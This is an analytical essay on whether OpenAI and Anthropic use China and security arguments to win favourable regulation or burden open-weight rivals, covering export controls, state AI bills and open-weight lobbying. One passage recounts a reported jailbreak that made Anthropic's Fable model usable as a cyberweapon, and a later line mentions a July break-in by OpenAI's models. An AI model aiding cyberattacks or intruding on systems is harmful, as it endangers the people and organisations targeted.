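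OpenAI wanted to keep a modified version of a Biden-era system that sorted countries into three tiers for exports of AI technology. Allies would be in the top tier, countries that had let chips leak to China in the middle, and China and a few others at the bottom, with no access. Data centres in top-tier countries might have to meet security conditions, including protecting model weights and checking staff. They might also be barred from using Chinese equipment and Chinese models that endangered users' privacy or made it easier to steal intellectual property.

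Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that by "models" OpenAI might have meant DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both. This matters because users of the online service send their data to DeepSeek, while a company that downloads a model can run it on its own machines.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, accused OpenAI of protectionism. It argued that OpenAI wanted to become a national champion, "promoted and protected by the state", and used "democratic AI" to mean its own products. The group also denied that DeepSeek was state-subsidised or state-controlled. OpenAI based its claim of state control mainly on Chinese law, which is evidence only that Beijing could direct DeepSeek.

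The group overstated OpenAI's request when it described the filing as a call to ban a competitor, since OpenAI only listed a ban among conditions that data centres might have to meet. But other parts of the filing better support the charge that OpenAI used China as a convenient argument. OpenAI cited China when it asked the federal government to override state AI laws and let companies train on copyrighted material. Without that permission, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also warned about Chinese theft while asking for temporary waivers from the government's cloud security review, which it considered slow and of unproven benefit.

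OpenAI was lukewarm about legal limits on where companies may send model weights. It wrote that such controls, "if any", should balance protecting American property against spreading American models. A company mainly worried that China might get the weights would probably have been keener to limit how many foreign data centres held them.

The filing is therefore fairly strong evidence that OpenAI chose its language to suit its audience. Chris Lehane, who signed it, told Fox Business that the administration had been "incredibly accessible", so OpenAI could easily have learned which arguments worked. He may also have believed what he wrote about China.

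### Before and after the change of administration

The labs' documents from 2025 mention China far more than their main security documents from 2023 do. The White House commitments of July 2023 don't name China, and Anthropic's proposals that month also described the attackers only in general terms. OpenAI's 2025 filing refers to China or its ruling party more than 30 times in 15 pages, and Amodei's essay is about competition with China throughout.

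This comparison is rough, because companies agreed the 2023 commitments with the government, while the filing was a lobbying document and the essay was about export controls. Officials were also worried about China well before Trump returned to office. The United States had restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and the head of the NSA was warning about AI theft in 2023, so a lab that wanted to exploit those worries could have done so then.

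Altman was already making the China argument by July 2024. "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," he said in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). He was addressing Joe Biden's administration, so OpenAI didn't invent the argument for Trump. At the time, Altman wanted a US-led coalition and more urgency from the government. In 2025 OpenAI added a request for freedom from what it called "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

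The timing of Anthropic's statements is harder to interpret. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, so a lab alarmed by the model and a lab courting the new president would both have talked more about China that month. A few weeks earlier, after the election but before R1's release, Amodei had published an article in favour of chip controls with Matt Pottinger, an official from Trump's first administration.

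### Anthropic's lost customers

Anthropic has also accepted foreseeable costs. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries where it doesn't offer its models. The Decoder reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and that it also covered customers who used Claude through a cloud provider.

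An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company wanted to limit Beijing's use of its technology for military and intelligence purposes. The executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The Pentagon award that Anthropic had received two months earlier was worth at most about the same amount.

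Outsiders can't check the estimate, and a company that wants credit for a sacrifice has reason to overstate it. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, called the rule the first formal public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. But he told AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that its immediate commercial effect "may be modest", because Chinese groups already faced barriers and were choosing local AI.

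Anthropic could also hope to recover some of the cost, because the rule made it harder for Chinese developers to distil Claude and might have pleased officials. The rule is therefore only moderate evidence that Anthropic shares the belief about China, though it is better evidence than speeches.

### Disagreeing with the White House about chips

Officials who distrust China disagree about what to sell it. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, describes one camp that wants to keep advanced technology at home and another that wants to sell it everywhere, so that the world builds on American products. The Trump administration moved towards selling when it approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

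Amodei argued in January 2025 that the United States should ban exports to China of even the weaker H20 chip. He didn't change his position when the White House did. In July 2026 he again called for tighter chip controls, Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). This also put him at odds with Nvidia, which wanted to sell to China and had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

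If Anthropic had talked about China mainly to please the administration, it would probably have stopped calling for chip export controls. It may instead have been courting members of Congress who wanted stricter controls. It also has commercial reasons to support them, because they hold back Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. Amodei denied that the controls were "a way to duck the competition between the US and China". Even an executive who cared only about profit would have had to weigh these benefits against angering both the president and a major investor and supplier. Anthropic's willingness to anger them supports the view that its position is sincere.

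### The export controls of June 2026

The US government then applied export controls to Anthropic itself. On 2 June, the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models and, according to Axios, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

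The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it useful as a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

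Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had found only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models for such narrow failures would stop almost every new release in the industry.

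Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the government's legal theory plausible but uncertain. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public consultation. Weights fit the legal definition of technology best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude. A control on weights alone would have affected the company's foreign staff but not ordinary users. To cut off those users, the government had to argue that using a model remotely, or receiving dangerous answers from it, was also an export. The United States had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

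The order applied to Britons and Canadians as much as to Chinese citizens. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball found this baffling from an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on one supplier. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promoted it as free of border restrictions.

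The government restored some access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on model releases, and to disclose any malicious use of the two models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, described the result as a licensing system that officials denied running and whose rules they seemed to make up as they went.

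The episode exposed a risk in telling officials that AI models are strategic assets. Officials who agree that rivals must not steal a model may also ask why foreigners should be able to rent it, and may conclude that the government should decide who gets access.

### Whether Anthropic's warnings invited the controls

Some critics blamed Anthropic for its own troubles. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Amodei's "fear-mongering" had finally paid off. The Financial Times compared how often each company or its chief executive used words related to risk, regulation or restrictions in official statements, social media posts and articles in 2026. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) republished the results.

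| | Anthropic and Amodei | OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-related words per 1,000 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Uses of "risk" | 336 | 30 |
| Uses of "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |
| Uses of "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |

Anthropic used risk-related language about eight times as often as OpenAI. Its products may explain part of the difference, since it is hard to describe Mythos, which finds software flaws, without the word "vulnerability". The newspaper also found that Anthropic's use of such language had roughly halved since the same period of 2023. The company may have become less worried, or may have wanted to sound less alarming to customers and officials. The count doesn't cover mentions of China, so it can't show whether Anthropic replaced warnings about risk with warnings about China.

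It also cannot show that the warnings caused the order. The immediate cause was the reported jailbreak, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had warned about risk far less, so a lab evidently didn't need to warn loudly to attract restrictions. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and that order shut down models already in use.

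That difference may have more to do with Anthropic's poor relations with the administration. Fortune reported that after the order, Pete Hegseth celebrated the Pentagon's earlier decision to throw the company out. The digital rights group EFF saw the controls as part of the same campaign against Anthropic, though it thought the company had added to public anxiety about its models. *Fable's Iron Curtain*, a newsletter essay, attributes the order partly to a personality clash between Amodei and officials. It also describes Anthropic's leaders as sincere, and says Amodei's essay on AI policy seemed to anticipate the order because he had understood early what such models would mean for governments.

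In that essay, published days before the order, Amodei wanted the power to block dangerous models to come with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. A company that asks for a fair procedure makes it easier for officials to argue that they should be able to intervene, even though it hasn't agreed to an arbitrary procedure.

### What an unforeseen cost can show

Even if the warnings helped cause the order, the loss is weak evidence of why Anthropic gave them unless the company foresaw it. To use invented numbers, if its managers saw a 2% chance that another year of warnings would lead to an order costing $500 million, the expected cost of the warnings was $10 million. An observer who looked only at the loss would overestimate the cost Anthropic had been willing to accept by a factor of fifty.

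The managers had little reason to expect this particular penalty, because the White House had just ruled out mandatory licensing. But they could have expected some punishment, since federal agencies had already stopped using Claude after the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's behaviour after June, when it knew the danger, is more informative.

Anthropic told investors in its October S-1 that its positions had drawn criticism from influential politicians and might continue to. Stanciuc reported that the possible consequences it listed included investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. It also listed the return of the export controls as a risk. Anthropic still expected to continue its advocacy. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes its warnings that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative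 to competitors" and that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors".

A lab that spoke up mainly to please the administration would have had good reason to announce a quieter approach, so Anthropic's plan to continue counts against that motive. But Anthropic wrote only that it would "likely" continue, which leaves it free to stop, and its lawyers had reason to disclose the political risk whatever its managers intended. That risk may also have fallen by October. Lansing notes that Amodei had attended Trump's summit for AI executives the month before and dined privately with him. Anthropic could also withstand a fight with the administration. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it in July as politically isolated but perhaps the strongest AI lab in the world, with a valuation of $965 billion.

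The advocacy described in the S-1 is mostly about AI regulation and safety in general. It includes a call for standards that keep AI's abilities from advancing faster than the "safety, alignment, and security practices" they require, but a company with no strong views on China could have written the same. Anthropic's position on chips and its refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies are better evidence of its views on China, because each risked revenue or important relationships over China specifically.

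## Burdening competitors that release their weights

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a lab that campaigns against China may also be campaigning against its cheapest competition. Some critics think much of the labs' talk about security is aimed at this competition, and that the labs describe weights as dangerous so that governments will make it expensive or illegal to release them.

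### Why a company might ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation of their own industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that, in general, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler thought an industry might want the state to keep out new competitors or suppress substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to suppress margarine. A free model that does most of what a paid one does is such a substitute.

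In 1983 Bruce Yandle described the alliances that can produce such rules. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because they sold more when the legal shops closed. A politician could help the bootleggers while giving the Baptists' reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this story to AI in June 2023. Yandle's moralists and profiteers were different people, but a lab may employ both, and one executive may have both motives.

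Also in 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The rule has to raise rivals' costs by more, so that the company can increase its prices. As an example with invented numbers, suppose cloud companies run open-weight models for $4 per unit of work and charge that much. Customers will pay a closed lab $3 more for a better model, so the lab charges $7, and its own cost is $5.

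| Rule | Added cost for open models | Added cost for the lab | Lab's price | Lab's profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $7 | $2 |
| Weighs mostly on open models | $2 | $0.50 | $9 | $3.50 |
| Weighs equally on both | $1 | $1 | $8 | $2 |
| Exempts open models | $0 | $1 | $7 | $1 |

The lab profits only if the rule raises the cost of open models more than it raises the lab's own costs. A ban on open models would help the lab most, because no cheap alternative would then limit its price. The example assumes that customers buy the same amount at every price. If they bought less as prices rose, the lab would gain less.

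### When a security rule prevents open release

Developers can still publish their weights under a rule that requires them to guard unreleased ones, but not under a rule that requires them to keep every capable model's weights from outsiders. A safety test can also prevent open release, even if it doesn't mention weights. If a closed model and an open one can both help someone make a pathogen, the closed lab can pass the test by adding classifiers that block such requests. The open developer can add the same classifiers, but users can remove them, so a realistic tester would mostly discount them.

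The labs' main requests compare as follows.

| Request | What it would require | Could a developer still publish weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 | A licence for the most capable models | Depends on the terms of the licence |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Protection of unreleased weights | Yes |
| OpenAI's infrastructure proposals, May 2024 | Encryption of weights until they reach an approved chip | Yes, unless a law made this compulsory for every advanced model |
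| OpenAI's filing, March 2025 | Security conditions for data centres in allied countries | Yes, but Chinese developers might lose customers |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Protection against theft, and testing for catastrophic risks | Yes, if the model is safe enough without removable safeguards |
| Amodei's statement, July 2026 | Testing of all sufficiently capable models before release | Same as above |

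None of these requests would ban open release outright. The demands to protect weights from theft hardly burden developers who release their weights, so the critics' argument depends mostly on licensing and testing, which the labs often request in the same documents.

### Accusations in 2023 and 2025

Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he did not want to hold back start-ups or open-source projects. At the end of October, however, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture regulation, and warned that a few companies would control AI. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments.

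LeCun and Ng had interests of their own. LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away its Llama models, and Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups. They were also attacking warnings of extinction and proposals for licences, not calls to protect weights. Meta had signed the White House commitments on weight security three months earlier.

The argument resumed in October 2025, when Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about why people should fear AI as well as welcome it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. A week later Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue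 below $500 million.

The point about customers only partly answers the charge. Anthropic earns money from start-ups that build apps on Claude and loses it to those that publish rival models, so a lab could want the first kind to thrive and still want to hinder the second. The exemption is a better answer because it spared both kinds.

### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models so far. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. K3 was not especially cheap. The Decoder put its cost at about $0.94 per task, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6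 Sol and about half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But once Moonshot published the weights, any cloud company could offer the model and compete on price.

Three days after the launch, Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported the next day that officials had considered several measures against Chinese models in 2025. One would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared the measures would harm innovation blocked them all, but some of those colleagues had since left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea.

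An unnamed source close to the administration also told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. If Anthropic was one of those labs, Amodei's later denial was false. But the source did not name a lab, and "allies" could include people no lab had sent. The claim is a reason to look for meeting records, but it is weak evidence without them.

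OpenAI and Anthropic openly warned policymakers that month about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models.

On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models lower costs, prevent a few providers from controlling AI, and let many researchers find and fix weaknesses. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release, but thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and noted that thieves can breach closed labs too. They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", which does not rule out later ones.

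The number of signatories grew quickly:

- 24 July: 25, in the original letter.
- About 27 July: 77, according to PPC Land, which attributes this number to the first day.
- 2 August: 235, according to Willison.
- 3 August: more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

None of the three leading closed labs signed the letter at first. Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, but Anthropic never signed. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) noted that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had still not signed on 27 July, but it had done so by early August.

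### Amodei's reply

In his statement of 27 July, Amodei denied seeking a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He thought it pointless to ban American businesses from using Chinese models, because terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He also thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and never published.

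He instead proposed chip controls, action against distillation and compulsory safety testing. Only the testing would apply to both open and closed models. He admitted that it would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

Amodei agreed with the letter on competition and customer choice, but not on security. He doubted that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared it would help attackers more, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. He wanted to use tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous, although in the same statement he said they could be riskier because developers can't monitor or withdraw them.

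Masnick (2026) was unconvinced. He accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, and pointed out that the company had never released an open model. The proposal for compulsory testing gives some support to this charge, because a very capable open model could fail a test that a closed model with the same abilities would pass. But this would be true even if Amodei had no commercial interest in the matter, because safeguards that can be removed give less protection.

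Signing the letter would have done Anthropic little harm and spared it a week of bad publicity. A lab that wanted to hinder open models could have signed and kept lobbying in private, so Anthropic's refusal suggests that Amodei disagreed with the text, whatever his reasons. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of its aims. OpenAI signed within days of warning officials about open models, and only after its absence from the letter had become news.

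### What the signers stood to gain

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspected that every company in the debate had a business reason to oppose a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and it needs other customers because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its largest, are trying to depend on it less. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already called Chinese open models "excellent". Replit builds coding tools on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he would welcome. OpenAI may have worried less about open weights than about officials deciding which models a company can sell, weeks after they had forced Anthropic's off the market.

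Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the original signers sold access to a closed frontier model. This is roughly right, but Microsoft sells OpenAI's closed models through its cloud, and Meta had begun to offer developers a closed model of its own.

The customers for open models include some of the world's richest companies, and they organised within about a week of Kimi K3's launch. This makes the dispute a poor fit for economists' usual explanation of regulatory capture, which is that a few companies gain a lot from a rule while millions of customers each lose too little to organise.

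They also seem to have won, at least for a while. In early August the White House finished a framework under which companies voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. It explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models that have already been released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. This closely resembles the last row of the table of invented costs, in which the closed lab bears a burden that open models escape.

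### Anthropic's exemption for small developers

Anthropic made its most detailed proposal for binding rules in June 2026, in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Covered developers would have to secure their weights, test their defences, and report any "unauthorized exfiltration" of weights to a government agency within 15 days. A developer that deliberately publishes its weights has authorised the copying, so these clauses alone do not prevent open release.

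The enforcement clauses would burden open models more than closed ones. An agency could act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". In extreme cases it could require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which is impossible once others have downloaded the weights. Anthropic also wanted the agency to hold all covered models with equal capabilities to the same standards, so openness would not be an offence in itself. But a company planning a very capable open model would face a legal risk that a closed lab could manage by adding safeguards later.

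Niels Provos, a security engineer, argues in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026) that the exemption does not remove the barrier to competition, because a start-up can experiment freely below the threshold but crosses it just as it becomes a serious rival. The spending test can catch a company before it has sold anything. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, evaluators and lawyers, so a law requiring them adds little to its costs. Anthropic suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as training gets cheaper. Provos reads this as a boundary designed to expand.

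If compliance cost $50 million a year (a made-up figure), it would take about 10% of revenue at a company just above the $500 million line, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. So Provos is right that the burden falls unevenly. But a rival that trains frontier models already spends far more than $50 million on computing power, so the rule would be a small barrier by comparison.

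His argument is strongest on foreign models. He thinks the present threshold may not cover Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models. For Fable 5, Anthropic charges $10 for every million tokens a customer sends and $50 for every million the model writes, while the same amounts cost $1.40 and $4.40 with GLM-5.2. A threshold based on capabilities could cover such models, but a US agency could enforce it only by restricting who may distribute, host or use them in the United States. Law-abiding American customers would lose a cheap product, while criminals could still download it. Amodei had made much the same objection to a ban on Chinese models.

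Provos also gives an example of what defenders could lose. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, commercial AI services refused to analyse the attack data. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 events in hours.

Anthropic has made its exemption more generous over time. In July 2025 it proposed transparency rules for companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in spending on research and capital, PPC Land reported. A year later it raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, which a lab trying to burden up-and-coming rivals would probably not do. But Anthropic may have copied that figure from California's law, and none of its main competitors earns less than that.

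OpenAI's June 2026 proposal was vaguer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI specified how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how to define the thresholds. Outsiders therefore can't tell which rivals the proposal would bind.

The argument about exemptions resumed in August, when Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices known for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sided mostly with Amodei. He accepted that large restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The law firm Mishcon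 de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), called a capability threshold with exemptions the right structure, but did not think AI labs should set the threshold alone.

### Sharing the cost of security

A lab might ask for the same rules because strong security would cost it too much if its rivals didn't adopt it too. For example, strong security might cost each of two equal labs $2 billion a year. A lab that adopts it alone also loses $3 billion in sales, because its products arrive later than its rival's. If the lab values preventing the danger at $4 billion, acting alone isn't worth the $5 billion total cost. If a law binds both labs, neither loses sales to the other, and each pays $2 billion for something it values at $4 billion. A lab that cared nothing about the danger would oppose the law, because it would lose $2 billion.

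Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation. In February 2026 it separated the safeguards it would adopt alone from stronger ones that it said needed action by the whole industry or the government. Mowshowitz found the same attitude to pacing AI development in Anthropic's S-1. But Provos cites the February policy as evidence for his account, that Anthropic can keep growing while it waits for a law that would make rivals adopt rules modelled on its practices.

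We therefore can't tell the two explanations apart by whether a lab wants a rule that covers everyone, or one that includes capable open models, because a careless competitor would undercut a careful lab on price whether or not it released its weights. The lab's attitude to its rivals' costs is better evidence, because it should welcome cheaper compliance if it only wants everyone to be secure, but not if it wants to hold rivals back.

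The evidence here slightly favours Anthropic. In July Amodei cited research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which he thought might make open-weight models safer. If it works, open developers could pass safety tests more easily. Anthropic also suggested public or pooled funding for the outside evaluators that every covered developer would need. But neither step required much sacrifice from Anthropic. It would be better evidence if Anthropic gave competitors free security tools, or kept supporting a law after legislators had exempted open models from it.

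### OpenAI and Meta as comparisons

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. This is evidence that it is not hostile to open weights in general, because a company that wanted governments to treat all published weights as dangerous would be unlikely to publish its own. But both models were weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, so they took few customers from its main business. We can therefore infer little from the release about how OpenAI would treat a free model as good as its flagship.

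Meta's change of business helps test whether a company's position on open weights simply follows how it releases its own models. In July 2024, when Meta was giving away Llama, Mark Zuckerberg argued that keeping weights closed would not stop foreign spies, since models fit on a small drive and most technology companies could not prevent their theft. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and in 2026 it launched its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights. Meta was still among the first 25 signers of the July letter, although by then it should have been asking for limits on open weights if its position had simply followed its releases. It may have hoped to publish weights again, or expected to gain from cheap models that weakened the market leaders.

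### What research on AI lobbying has measured

Researchers have studied the influence of AI companies, but not whether labs use security rules to hinder open-weight competitors. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen described companies influencing the policy agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none, whereas Sacks and Provos fear rules that are too strict. The study collected expert opinions and didn't measure what companies did.

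According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge showed in 2025 how technical claims about safety can steer officials towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. Their argument describes how regulatory capture might work, but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI, after removing short and duplicate ones. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, which does not fit some scholars' fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Businesses were also no more likely than other groups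 to cite their own work.

The study gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But it covers businesses of every kind, and a lab that wanted to burden its competitors could lobby for that in private meetings. Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching a group's preferences does not by itself prove capture. Proving it would require evidence of what the group did to get the rule, such as the drafts and messages behind the visits that Axios' source described.

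## Whether labs accepted security rules that bind themselves

Messages between lobbyists and officials rarely become public, but labs often openly state their positions on particular bills. A lab that wants strong security for its own sake should accept duties that a court or agency can enforce, while one that mainly wants a good reputation or government contracts should prefer promises it can write and revise itself.

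A lab's position on a bill's security clauses has to be judged separately from its position on the rest of the bill. The same bill may require labs to guard their model weights and make them liable for harm their models cause, and a lab can oppose it because of the liability alone.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, directly required developers to protect models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers had to put in place reasonable technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. The state's attorney general could sue, and the penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

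OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to its author that it could drive companies out of California and that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. He mainly argued about who should make the rules, not whether labs should guard their weights. But OpenAI had published its own proposals for securing AI infrastructure three months earlier and, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, had called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023.

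Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It mainly asked that the state penalise poor precautions only after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent. It argued that nobody yet knew the right precautions, so the law should deter bad results rather than dictate methods. Legislators made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

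Anthropic's request is poorly suited to protecting model weights, because a thief may copy a model without anyone noticing and use it months later. A fine that comes only after a disaster does little to make a lab fix its defences in time. In 2024 Anthropic was willing to accept binding rules, but looser ones than those in the original bill. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs publicly backed SB 1047, so the companies that opposed it didn't speak for all their staff.

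### Laws that hold labs to their own standards

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, doesn't require a specific level of security. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. A lab could promise only SL2 on RAND's scale and still comply. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, so the fine alone wouldn't persuade a selfish lab to spend more on security. Evidence that the lab had broken a published promise could cost it more, through lost customers or a shareholder lawsuit.

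Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, while trade groups such as the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. The endorsement committed Anthropic to little that was new, since it already published the kind of framework the bill requires. OpenAI didn't openly oppose the bill, but in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a similar federal agreement.

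New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required written protections against theft by sophisticated attackers and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

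Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass the RAISE Act, but in June 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had taken no position on the bill. He complained that its definitions were vague and that it set multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations, which he thought would endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, answered that it didn't apply to small companies.

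Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires an annual independent audit of whether a lab follows its own framework. The maximum fines are the same as in New York, and the duties begin in January 2028. Both OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, according to Terms.Law (2026).

OpenAI had also supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes. OpenAI said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that the bill required very little of developers in return for "near total protection from liability". OpenAI's support for both bills suggests that it is more concerned about lawsuits than about yearly audits.

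### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies with the most capable models to protect those models adequately against theft. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. A company that signs the code must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing, and choose measures strong enough to stop them. The duty ends for a model once its developer publishes the weights. It also doesn't apply to a model that is weaker than one anybody can already download, so each strong open-weight release, such as Kimi K3, exempts more closed models.

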